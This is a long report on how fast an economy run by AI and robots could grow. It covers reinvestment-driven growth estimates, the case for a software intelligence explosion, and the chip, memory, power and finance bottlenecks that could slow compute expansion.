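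Construction delays lower growth further, especially when growth is fast. At the emergency level, a two-year delay for buildings lowers growth from 79% to 49%. Binder thinks much shorter delays are realistic for an automated economy. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and the average delay is about half the construction time because builders add materials gradually. With average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, growth is 59% even after the allowance for mining and fossil fuels.

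Finally, people consume part of what the economy produces. Including a standard economic model of how much people would choose to save roughly halves the growth rate. This table shows how growth falls as Binder adds each step.

| Included so far | Current factory use | Full capacity | Emergency level | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 61% | 77% | 85% | 138% |
| Robots and compute | 56% | 72% | 79% | 126% |
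| Costlier mining and fossil fuels | 51% | 64% | 70% | 120% |
| Construction delays | 45% | 55% | 59% | 95% |
| Consumption | 23% | 30% | 32% | 57% |

With everything included, the economy doubles in about three years at current factory use, 2.2 years at the emergency level and 1.2 years if factories run 168 hours a week. "Doubling in about a year" refers to the middle of the table, before accounting for consumption. In a simpler example from Binder's August 2026 essay, an economy that reinvests half of its output doubles every 20 months.

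The pessimistic doubling time of just over two years also leaves out depletion, delays and consumption. If these slowed growth in the same proportion as they do under the central cost estimates, growth in the pessimistic case at current factory use would be about 14% a year, with a doubling time of five years. That is much slower than Binder's headline figure but several times faster than any rich country grows today.

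The savings rate is harder to predict than any physical quantity. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder expects the share consumed to change because adding machines would no longer require adding workers, and because those who saved less would fall behind their competitors. If two equal countries could each grow 80% a year by reinvesting everything, and one reinvested only half, it would have less than half the other's output after two years. This is a good reason to expect high savings among rivals, but a weaker one if a few owners have no close competitor, or if governments tax machines to support people who have lost their wages.

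### Starting from today's economy

These growth rates apply only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how long the changeover would take.

A simple version supposes that investors put a fixed share i of today's output into a separate, fully automated sector each year. That sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at its self-reproduction rate g. If a dollar of yearly output requires k dollars of capital, the automated sector matches today's whole economy after

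**ln(1 + gk/i)/g years**

Because of the logarithm, the size of the initial investment has only a modest effect on how soon total output doubles. Doubling takes about five years if 13% of output goes into the automated sector, roughly the share Americans now invest in physical capital, and about twelve years if only 0.1% does.

Binder's fuller model covers 71 industries and keeps consumption at or above today's level, with a planner choosing what to expand and when. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already large and need a lot of capital, so Binder uses their output as a proxy for the size of the economy. With no construction delays and no increase in consumption, utilities double in 4.3 years at current factory use and 2.4 years at the emergency level.

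If people save half of output and delays average six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even at the emergency level, and the next takes only 2.3. If they save 30% and delays average a year, the first doubling takes almost seven years. Saving more than about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for their parts gains a few months at most.

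Even under Binder's assumptions, full automation would bring several years of rebuilding before output doubled in a single year. During those years, statistics on total output might look fairly ordinary while machinery production soared. The rebuilding could start later than in the model, where the planner redirects investment immediately, or earlier, if some of it happens before AI can do every job.

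### Choosing production methods for cheap labour

Up to this point, Binder assumes that factories use the methods of 2017 with robots in place of people. But companies chose those methods when labour was expensive, and often bought costly machines to avoid hiring. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets companies choose again among existing methods, this time with cheap AI workers.

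Automated firms don't need offices or payroll departments. They can also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine's later years matter little when the economy doubles every year.

Older production methods can also support faster growth. The rate at which the US economy could reproduce itself if labour were free has fallen by more than half since 1947, because companies have replaced workers with machines and now need more capital for each dollar of output. An old steel mill with many workers and little equipment would be expensive to run today, but it could be the better design in an economy with cheap robots.

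With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a self-reproduction rate of 100% to 200% a year, or a doubling every four to eight months before consumption. This estimate is less secure than the earlier ones because it compares goods across seven decades, relies on rough estimates of how cheaply people could build machines, and doesn't recalculate the effects of depletion. The safest part is removing what only human workers need, which alone gives growth of 88% at the emergency level if construction is fast.

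### A separate estimate for robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also conclude that physical infrastructure could copy itself about once a year with current physical technology. They describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers more effectively, which raises physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, which makes factories fully autonomous and lets the whole stock of robots and factories double about yearly. Later, very small machines that can build almost any structure make copying faster still.

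*The Industrial Explosion* differs from Binder mainly in its starting point. Binder's transition starts with today's industries, which need several years to change their mix of products. In *The Industrial Explosion*, AI makes production much more efficient before robots take over. If that stage went as Davidson and Hadshar expect, the robot economy would start with far more machinery, and most of Binder's several years of rebuilding could happen during that stage. However, a tenfold increase with human labor is a bold forecast, and the yearly doubling afterwards doesn't depend on it.

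The two estimates agree, which is some evidence for a doubling time of about a year, but they aren't fully independent because Davidson commented on drafts of Binder's work. Binder also lists Hanson's 2001 paper among the estimates that agree. Hanson's doubling time of 18 months is similar, but it depends on falling computer prices, so it doesn't support fast growth from reinvestment alone.

Trammell and Korinek find in a range of models that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it unless production were also automated.

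### Full automation comes first

All of these estimates assume that AI can already do human work, so we can't use them to predict when fast growth will start. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula counts an AI as a full replacement for a worker, and Binder's tables contain no human labour. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology. In August 2026, Binder judged that AI systems were still far from able to do all human work, and reported failing to automate even Binder's own job.

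If a few tasks remained beyond AI, growth could still be fast for a while. Binder gives the example of an economy where people must still do one task in 20. Workers released from the other 19 could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers. This works only if the released workers can learn the remaining task and are in the right place to do it. A shortage of specialists could slow growth much sooner.

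The need for near-full automation also helps explain why decades of investment in computers have not produced fast growth. Shulman points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that computers have done only a small share of the economy's tasks, so a shortage of other inputs soon limited the gains from more computing. Historically, doubling compute has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. Shulman expects that fraction to rise towards one, or beyond, as AI can replace people in more kinds of work. If it stays near a fifth while AI takes on more tasks, that will count against the reinvestment view.

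## The view that better software can replace better hardware

Better software lets existing chips run more AI workers, so the workforce can grow without the purchase of new machines that falling prices and reinvestment rely on. Some researchers therefore expect software to drive the takeoff, especially once AI itself improves the software.

Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, makes this case in detail in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The report supposes that the stock of chips stops growing on the day AI becomes able to do every task in AI research. If software still improved faster and faster after that, Forethought would call it a software intelligence explosion.

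### How the loop works

AI researchers make AI software more efficient, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones, who find further improvements.

The AI workforce would be large from the start, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that this number would grow to many millions within a few years. But the first AI able to do the research might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

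Improvements get harder to find, which works against the loop. In Forethought's illustration, each AI researcher writes one paper a month. One researcher writes two papers in two months, which doubles efficiency, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers then at work need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

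Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The first takes two months, the second one and a half, and the third just over one. Taken literally, the model implies that efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Realistically, it would mean very fast progress until physical limits or something else outside the model slowed it.

### The threshold

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, but the previous doubling also made twice as many AI researchers available, so it takes the same time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

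The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month. Forethought works through r = 0.7 and r = 3, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 13 times higher after a year |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 46 times higher after a year |
| 1 | the same | about 4,100 times higher after a year |
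| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | no finite limit after 9 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | no finite limit after 2.7 months |

With r at 0.7, successive doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r at 3, they take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even r = 0.7 gives a 32-fold improvement in ten months, so an r below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, but it does make the starting speed more important. Forethought estimates that the present doubling time is about six months and guesses that AI researchers would cut it to a month or two. If the first doubling still took six months, r = 0.7 would give only a 3.4-fold gain in the first year.

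The starting speed depends on hardware, as the equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes clear. With A for software efficiency and C for the stock of compute, AI labour is C × A, and

**yearly increase in A = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)**

Here δ is a constant, λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth in A accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This condition doesn't include C, so more chips make research faster from the start but don't determine whether it then accelerates. On this view, cheap hardware helps because it leaves a large stock of chips for AI researchers to use, but hardware prices don't have to keep falling.

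*A* measures only how much AI labour the chips can supply. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the equation therefore describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. If AI researchers could also make their successors smarter, progress could be faster than the equation implies.

### How fast software efficiency is rising

Training has quickly become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They also review estimates of efficiency gains across all parts of model development, which range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year.

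The number of AI workers depends on how efficiently models run, and the best evidence for that comes from prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the price of running each model on a test by multiplying archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the amount of text the model read and wrote. Among models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, they estimated that the price of a given score fell about fivefold a year on a test of PhD-level science and about twelvefold a year on competition mathematics. They summarise the fall as five- to tenfold a year.

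Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and from competition, which cuts companies' profit margins, rather than from better software. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so sellers have little room to charge above cost. The price of reaching a given score with them fell about 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of about 1.4, leaving a gain of roughly threefold a year from software.

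The threefold figure applies to the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the same method gives a gain of 1.9-fold a year in mathematics and a slight loss in science. Some of the threefold gain may also come from better hardware. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity, measured in operations per second, had grown 2.6-fold. The first measure, unlike the second, accounts for memory and communication between chips.

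Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report a larger fall, of 13-fold a year, in the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. For example, reaching one science score cost $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 by mid-2026. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives this fall as roughly 725-fold.

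The 13-fold and threefold figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 13-fold figure is the total fall in price from all causes, so the comparable figure from Gundlach and colleagues is their five- to tenfold. The remaining gap could come from the choice of tests and the years covered. If hardware and competition contributed as much to the 13-fold fall as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' data, software alone would have cut prices fourfold to eightfold a year.

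A customer deciding whether to replace an employee cares about the whole fall in the price of AI, but only the part that comes from better software increases the amount of work a fixed stock of chips can do. A company that halves its profit margin lowers its price without getting any more work out of its chips.

Even a threefold gain in software efficiency each year is much faster than hardware progress. Hardware progress alone would take about eight years to cut the cost of an AI worker tenfold, while software that triples in efficiency every year would take about two. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, that could be enough to make reinvestment fast even if chips never got cheaper. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year is based on a tenfold efficiency gain. With a threefold gain, their estimate would be 7.5-fold.

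### Why the newest models cost more to run

While the price of reaching a fixed score has been falling, the price of running the best available model on the same tests has risen between threefold and 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Newer models are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the best score becomes ten times as expensive.

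Higher spending per question was associated with about half of the progress over time on the science test, but with much less of the progress on the mathematics and programming tests.

The first AI able to do a particular job will probably be one of these expensive models, but its cost could then fall quickly. The price of achieving the highest science scores in the data fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. An AI worker that is too expensive to employ when it first appears might be affordable a year later on the same chips.

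### Estimates of research returns

Fast progress alone doesn't put r above 1, because the number of researchers has been growing fast too. Forethought relies mainly on work by Epoch AI that compares efficiency gains with the growth of research effort in several fields. The central estimates of r are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The value for image recognition plausibly lies anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4.

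Forethought's best guess for r in AI software is between 1 and 4. This is higher than most of these figures because gains in training multiply with other gains, such as better prompting, and because efficiency data don't capture new abilities. Forethought thinks each of these might double r. Both adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the conclusion depends on them. Allowing for a fixed stock of chips halves Forethought's range to between 0.5 and 2. The same halving would lower the unadjusted figure for image recognition from 1.4 to 0.7.

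Cunningham and colleagues (2026) estimate that r is almost exactly 1. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency to be tripling each year, and they find that research staff and the compute used for experiments have also been roughly tripling. The estimate is sensitive to the efficiency figure, with r at 2.1 if efficiency rises tenfold a year and 0.8 if it rises 2.5-fold. Research effort may also have started growing faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

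Because humans still do much of the research, Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how much AI would have to help for progress to accelerate now. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. If r is 1, those seven points would have to triple research productivity, an increase of about 15% per point.

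Recent progress falls short of that threshold. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI, after models had gained 16 points since early 2025. That works out to a 9% speedup per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the speedup. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have been gaining 14 points a year. At that rate, research productivity would have to rise about sevenfold a year to meet the threshold, but at 9% per point it would rise a little over threefold.

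The gap disappears if software efficiency is rising tenfold a year instead of threefold, because the threshold then drops to about 7% per point, which the engineers' figure already meets. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep growing as AI takes on more of the research.

### Experiments need compute

All past gains in software came while compute was growing rapidly. Researchers used the extra chips to test ideas, and about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training of its models. If the extra chips caused much of the progress, AI researchers added without more chips would mostly wait their turn to run experiments. Some forecasters therefore expect AI progress to slow if compute grows more slowly.

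A lack of experiments could severely limit how much extra thinking speeds up research. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of research is 1/(1/T + 1/X), where T is the amount of thinking and X is the number of experiments. With both at 1, the speed is 0.5. A thousand times as much thinking, with the same number of experiments, raises it only to 0.999, not quite double. The limit is looser if thinking can replace experiments more easily than this formula assumes. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how easily one replaces the other was inconclusive.

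Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given size takes half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. In the example, T, X and the speed of research then all double, and the loop continues. This works only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size. If they always need to test ideas on models close to the largest their chips can train, each experiment uses as many chips as before.

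Evidence is mixed on how much small experiments reveal about large models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, but forecasting how a known design will perform is easier than discovering a better one. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and others, which found that efficiency in the main phase of training rose 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements evidently help only in large models, so small tests would miss them. In the extreme case, a fixed stock of chips would have a best possible algorithm, and more advanced algorithms would be useless without more chips.

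AI could also get more out of each experiment. Forethought suggests that plentiful AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment runs, pick the most promising ideas to test and stop each run as soon as the important results are in. There is some evidence that AI is getting better at such choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by its Claude models and by human researchers. Models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026.

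That comparison doesn't measure how much compute better decisions save. If AI researchers needed half as much compute for each result, they could run as many experiments as if they had twice as many chips. But the world's AI computing capacity has recently been doubling about every seven months, so one such gain would make up for only about seven months of lost growth. To make up for a longer loss, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn more from the same compute.

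Research could also move towards methods that need few large experiments, such as better prompting or better tools for existing models. Forethought thinks these replies are strong enough to keep a software explosion plausible, but its range of 0.5 to 2 for r spans the threshold.

### Training time and coordination

Leading models take months to train, and an improvement that requires retraining can't help with research until the new model is ready. But with r at 3, the fifth doubling of efficiency would have to happen in under five days. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could make it possible to train a model ten times as large in a third of the time.

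*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that growth can become infinite at a particular date, as it does in the simple model, only if training time keeps shrinking towards zero. If each generation takes some minimum time, progress stays finite at every date but can still be faster than exponential. A minimum of a few weeks would therefore lengthen the later stages of a software explosion but not necessarily stop it.

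Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that only so many researchers can do useful work at once. No number of engineers joining a factory today could double its productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. AI researchers can share code and results instantly, which would raise the limit a great deal, but somebody still has to divide the work so that a million of them don't repeat one another's.

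If methods of coordination improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual threshold of r = 1 holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer or turns into steady exponential growth. We can't tell from past data which will happen, because human research teams never grew fast enough to reach the limit. On Trammell's account, an r above 1 is no longer enough to guarantee an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

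### Gains that stay inside AI research

AI may speed up only some parts of software research. For example, if two processes each use half of a model's compute and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, even if that process ends up needing no compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the parts AI hasn't learned to improve.

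They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that employers pay for. Researchers can quickly check whether a program runs faster, so AI can easily practise that kind of work. Judging a legal strategy or a manager's decision takes longer and requires data that may be scarce. AI could therefore become extremely good at improving its own code without becoming able to do many more jobs. In that case, the number of AI workers in the wider economy would rise much less than software efficiency.

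### Software and hardware together

A fixed stock of chips is a useful test case, but hardware would probably keep improving. Basil Halperin, an economist, has modelled both kinds of progress with Tom Davidson and others. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), AI labour is software quality times the number of chips times the calculations each chip can do. Software and chip design both improve through research, and the economy pays for more chips out of its output. With rounded estimates, growth becomes explosive if

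**0.5·f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5·f_h > 1**

where

- f_A is the share of tasks AI has taken over in general research,
- f_Y is the share in producing goods and services,
- f_S is the share in software research,
- f_h is the share in hardware research.

The number in front of each term reflects how strongly that activity feeds back into growth. Hardware research gets a 5 because each doubling of research on chips has historically led to about five doublings of their performance. Estimates for software range from 0.8 to 1.3, and Davidson and colleagues round this to 1.

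Automating all of software research and nothing else brings the total to exactly 1, the threshold. Automating only a fifth of hardware research would also bring it to 1. If AI automates all of software research and 5% of the tasks in each of the other three areas, the total rises to about 1.3. With software returns of only 0.8, it would be about 1.1, still above the threshold. Without hardware progress, however, the hardware term disappears, and the same software returns give a total below 0.9. In this model, software can therefore replace better hardware only if software returns are high enough, while automating a little hardware research makes up for low returns.

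*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere. Growth becomes explosive within six years in this simulation, and they find that this still happens despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The 2025 version lets every input substitute for every other, so a shortage of compute or data can't stop progress. It also leaves out the time needed to build new capital. If chip factories and power stations take years to build, the hardware part of the feedback loop would be slower than that model implies.

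## The view that chips, power and finance cannot expand fast enough

If an AI worker earned back the price of its hardware in a few weeks, its owner would have a strong reason to buy more. But the chips come from factories that take years to build and need machines that only one company sells. On this view, a sudden rush of money would mostly raise prices at first, because the industry can't turn it into working computers at the speed assumed in growth formulas.

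### Lithography machines

Chipmakers print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and RTÉ put their price at up to $300 million each. In April 2026, ASML expected to ship 60 of its best-selling EUV machines that year, 25% more than in 2025. By July it expected to ship about 65, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

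ASML plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and is considering a further 30% for 2028. Together, these increases would take it from 65 machines to about 110 in 2028. In October the company said this would not fully meet demand in either year, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML had started building a second major campus in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), but a site still under construction can't add much to supply in 2027.

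Chip output depends on all the machines in service, so it can grow more slowly than shipments. If chipmakers already had 300 machines, for example, another 65 would expand the fleet by only 22%. But ASML sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers, and demand for these has been strong.

### Chip factories

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's processors and most other advanced AI chips. According to SemiWiki, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. A factory funded in 2026 would therefore reach full output between 2029 and 2031. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a new manufacturing process, building the capacity for it and reaching high volume takes five to seven years.

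TSMC raised its capital budget from about $41 billion in 2025 to between $60 billion and $64 billion in 2026. Zhang Yaqi's *台积电法说会* (2026), a report on the company's October earnings call, counts nearly 25 construction projects under way and gives an average analyst forecast of $75 billion for 2027.

One of those projects suggests that Wei's range isn't a strict minimum. In October TSMC announced another factory in Tainan, using its established 3-nanometre process, and scheduled volume production for the first half of 2028. That is less than two years away, although planning may have started well before the announcement. TSMC is also converting equipment from an older process, which adds capacity without a new building.

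TSMC's finance chief said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans, because it prepares them with its equipment suppliers well in advance. This doesn't contradict ASML's warning, since TSMC could expand on schedule and still fail to meet demand. Wei had said in June that demand exceeded what TSMC could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

### Memory and packaging

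An AI processor needs fast memory beside it. Epoch AI earlier estimated that memory accounted for nearly half the cost of manufacturing Nvidia's B200 chip. The market researcher IDC says AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the world's available memory capacity (December 2026 forecast, covered in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). IDC expected the average smartphone to cost 29% more in 2026 and phone shipments to fall 14%.

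AI companies have been getting more memory partly by outbidding phone makers. They can't do this for long, because they already use half of memory capacity and taking the rest would only double their supply. After that, they would have to wait for new factories, which need clean rooms and lithography machines.

Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* reports that TSMC's packaging capacity is significantly tighter than its wafer production. But packaging may be the easiest shortage to relieve. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* reports that TSMC's capacity for its main AI packaging method is growing about 80% a year through 2027, partly because the company could convert a former display factory.

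### Power and data centres

A gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much electricity as a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency named delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the main limits on growth, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency doesn't expect developers to build all of them.

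Under governments' stated policies, the agency projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. AI accounts for three-quarters of the increase, which is enough to run roughly 44 gigawatts of equipment continuously. The largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI puts the largest sites at close to a gigawatt. At that ratio of computing capacity to power, 44 gigawatts could run about 100 million AI workers around the clock if each needed as much computation as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and none of the power went to training. If each worker needed ten times as much computation, the same power could run only about 10 million.

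Power may not be the tightest limit yet. According to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, TSMC's management said in January 2026 that its wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI, because large cloud companies had started planning for electricity five or six years earlier. That could change if chip supply keeps growing faster than the grid. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data centre power in 2025 and got about four times the computing capacity, so better chips gave it about a third more computation per watt. At that rate of improvement, 2.5 times as much new computing capacity would need 1.9 times as much power.

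### Why compute has grown faster than the factories

Despite these delays, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power shipped by Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled in a single quarter of 2026.

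If lithography capacity grows 30% a year, the remaining factor of 1.9 has to come from better chips and from capacity taken from other products. TSMC is running out of capacity to shift. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already brought in 66% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Giving that category all of TSMC's production would produce a one-time increase of only about half.

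If this shift ended and the compute from each wafer rose by 49% a year, as performance per dollar has done recently, compute sales would still grow about 1.9-fold a year. If hardware also stopped improving, they would grow only as fast as the factories, at around 30% a year. This calculation is rough because performance per wafer and per dollar can change at different rates, but it suggests that growth in compute sales would depend heavily on continued hardware progress.

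### What a two-year delay costs

Suppose an economy could double its machines every year if investments became productive immediately. Money spent on a project that takes two years to build would miss two doublings, so a $1 million project would have to be worth $4 million when finished to match faster investments.

If everything took two years to build, the whole economy would grow more slowly, and waiting would then cost less. Let g₀ be the growth rate without delays, g the rate with them, and T the delay in years. Ignoring wear,

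**g·e^(gT) = g₀**

The factor e^(gT) appears because today's new machines depend on investment made T years ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy would double every year without a delay, g₀ is 69%. A two-year delay lowers g to 35%, so the economy doubles every two years.

In practice, builders spend the money gradually. With an average delay of one year, the economy doubles every 19 months. A data centre's owner can also schedule delivery of the chips, which are the expensive part, for when the building is nearly ready.

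### The dispute over semiconductors

Binder doubts that chips would hold back an automated economy for long. Semiconductors make up a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and an industry with long lead times can compensate by having more plants under construction.

The arithmetic supports Binder when lead times are short. An industry that doubles every year and needs two years to build a plant has to be four times as large when today's projects finish, so it needs projects under way equal to three times its present capacity. If chip production used 1% of the economy's capital, these projects would tie up at most another 3%. But with a five-year lead time, the industry would need projects equal to 31 times its present capacity, which could tie up as much as 31% of the economy's capital. Wei's figures for building a factory and bringing it to full output total three to five years.

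Critics reply that money can't buy this many advanced chip factories at once, because the work is too complex and too few people know how to do it. Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk's companies have been planning, gives them some support, because Musk can raise the money for a factory but would find TSMC's experience in running one much harder to buy. In October 2026, Zhang reported, Wei said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, but insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant.

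The two sides disagree partly because Binder's growth rates describe an economy already set up for growth, with enough chip plants in progress, while the critics are thinking about the first years of a boom, before anyone has started the extra plants. The critics have the better case for those years, since ASML expects shortages in 2027 and 2028 despite record spending. Their case is weaker over a longer period, because AI that could do all human work could also learn to build and run chip factories.

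Chipmakers might get around the shortage by using older manufacturing processes, which don't need EUV machines. Constantin's comparison of Google and Nvidia chips shows that a specialised design can make up for a less advanced process. But chips made with older processes generally use more electricity for the same work, so they would put more strain on the grid.

### How GATE prices speed

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation could affect the economy, turns these bottlenecks into a cost. Buyers can expand compute as fast as they like, but the faster they do it, the more each unit costs. Let x be the year's purchases as a share of the existing stock of compute. GATE's equation for the cost of expansion implies that buyers pay, on average,

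**((1 + ax)^χ − 1)/(χax)**

times the normal price. Here a measures how strongly speed affects cost, and χ how steeply the cost rises. When x is tiny, buyers pay the normal price. The model uses values of χ above 2, on the grounds that chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production and that suppliers of specialised equipment are slow to expand.

With a = 1 and χ = 3, values chosen only for illustration, expanding the stock by 30% costs 1.33 times the normal price per unit, and expanding it by 100% costs 2.33 times the normal price. The table applies these values to the hypothetical AI worker introduced at the start, with the same $70,000 surplus, reinvestment share and depreciation.

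| Normal capital cost | Growth at fixed prices | Growth if speed raises prices |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 15% | 7% |
| $50,000 | 50% | 26% |
| $25,000 | 120% | 53% |
| $12,500 | 260% | 91% |

Cheaper hardware still speeds up growth, but by much less, because more of the money goes into higher prices. When the normal cost falls from $100,000 to $12,500, growth rises by 84 percentage points instead of 245.

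The result depends heavily on *a*. With *a* at 0.1, growth in the $25,000 row would be 104%. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. That expansion would have cost over four times the normal price with *a* at 1, but only about 21% more than normal with *a* at 0.1. Performance per dollar improved, so a low value fits 2025 better. However, suppliers had seen that expansion coming, and a sudden surge could be more expensive. The price of renting AI chips rose in 2026, which is a sign of some strain.

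GATE separately limits total compute by how much heat the Earth could get rid of. At Carlsmith's central estimate, that limit would allow about 6 quadrillion AI workers, so the constraint that matters during a takeoff in the model is the cost of expanding quickly.

### Robots as a parallel case

Robot parts are simpler than advanced chips, so robot production shows how fast a physical industry might grow when semiconductor factories don't limit it. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and had been doubling production every six months. They don't expect that pace to last, because production volumes are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

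They then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and capital was no longer scarce. The closest precedents are from wartime. American production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War increased demand, and 2.8-fold a year once demand had risen. The United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and government money. Across the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

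AI compute sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, already close to the wartime pace for fighter planes. The comparison somewhat overstates the chip industry's expansion, because the compute figure includes improvements in each chip, while the wartime figure measures only the number of aircraft.

The first delay in making more robots is building the factories. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though American carmakers have converted existing plants in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas.

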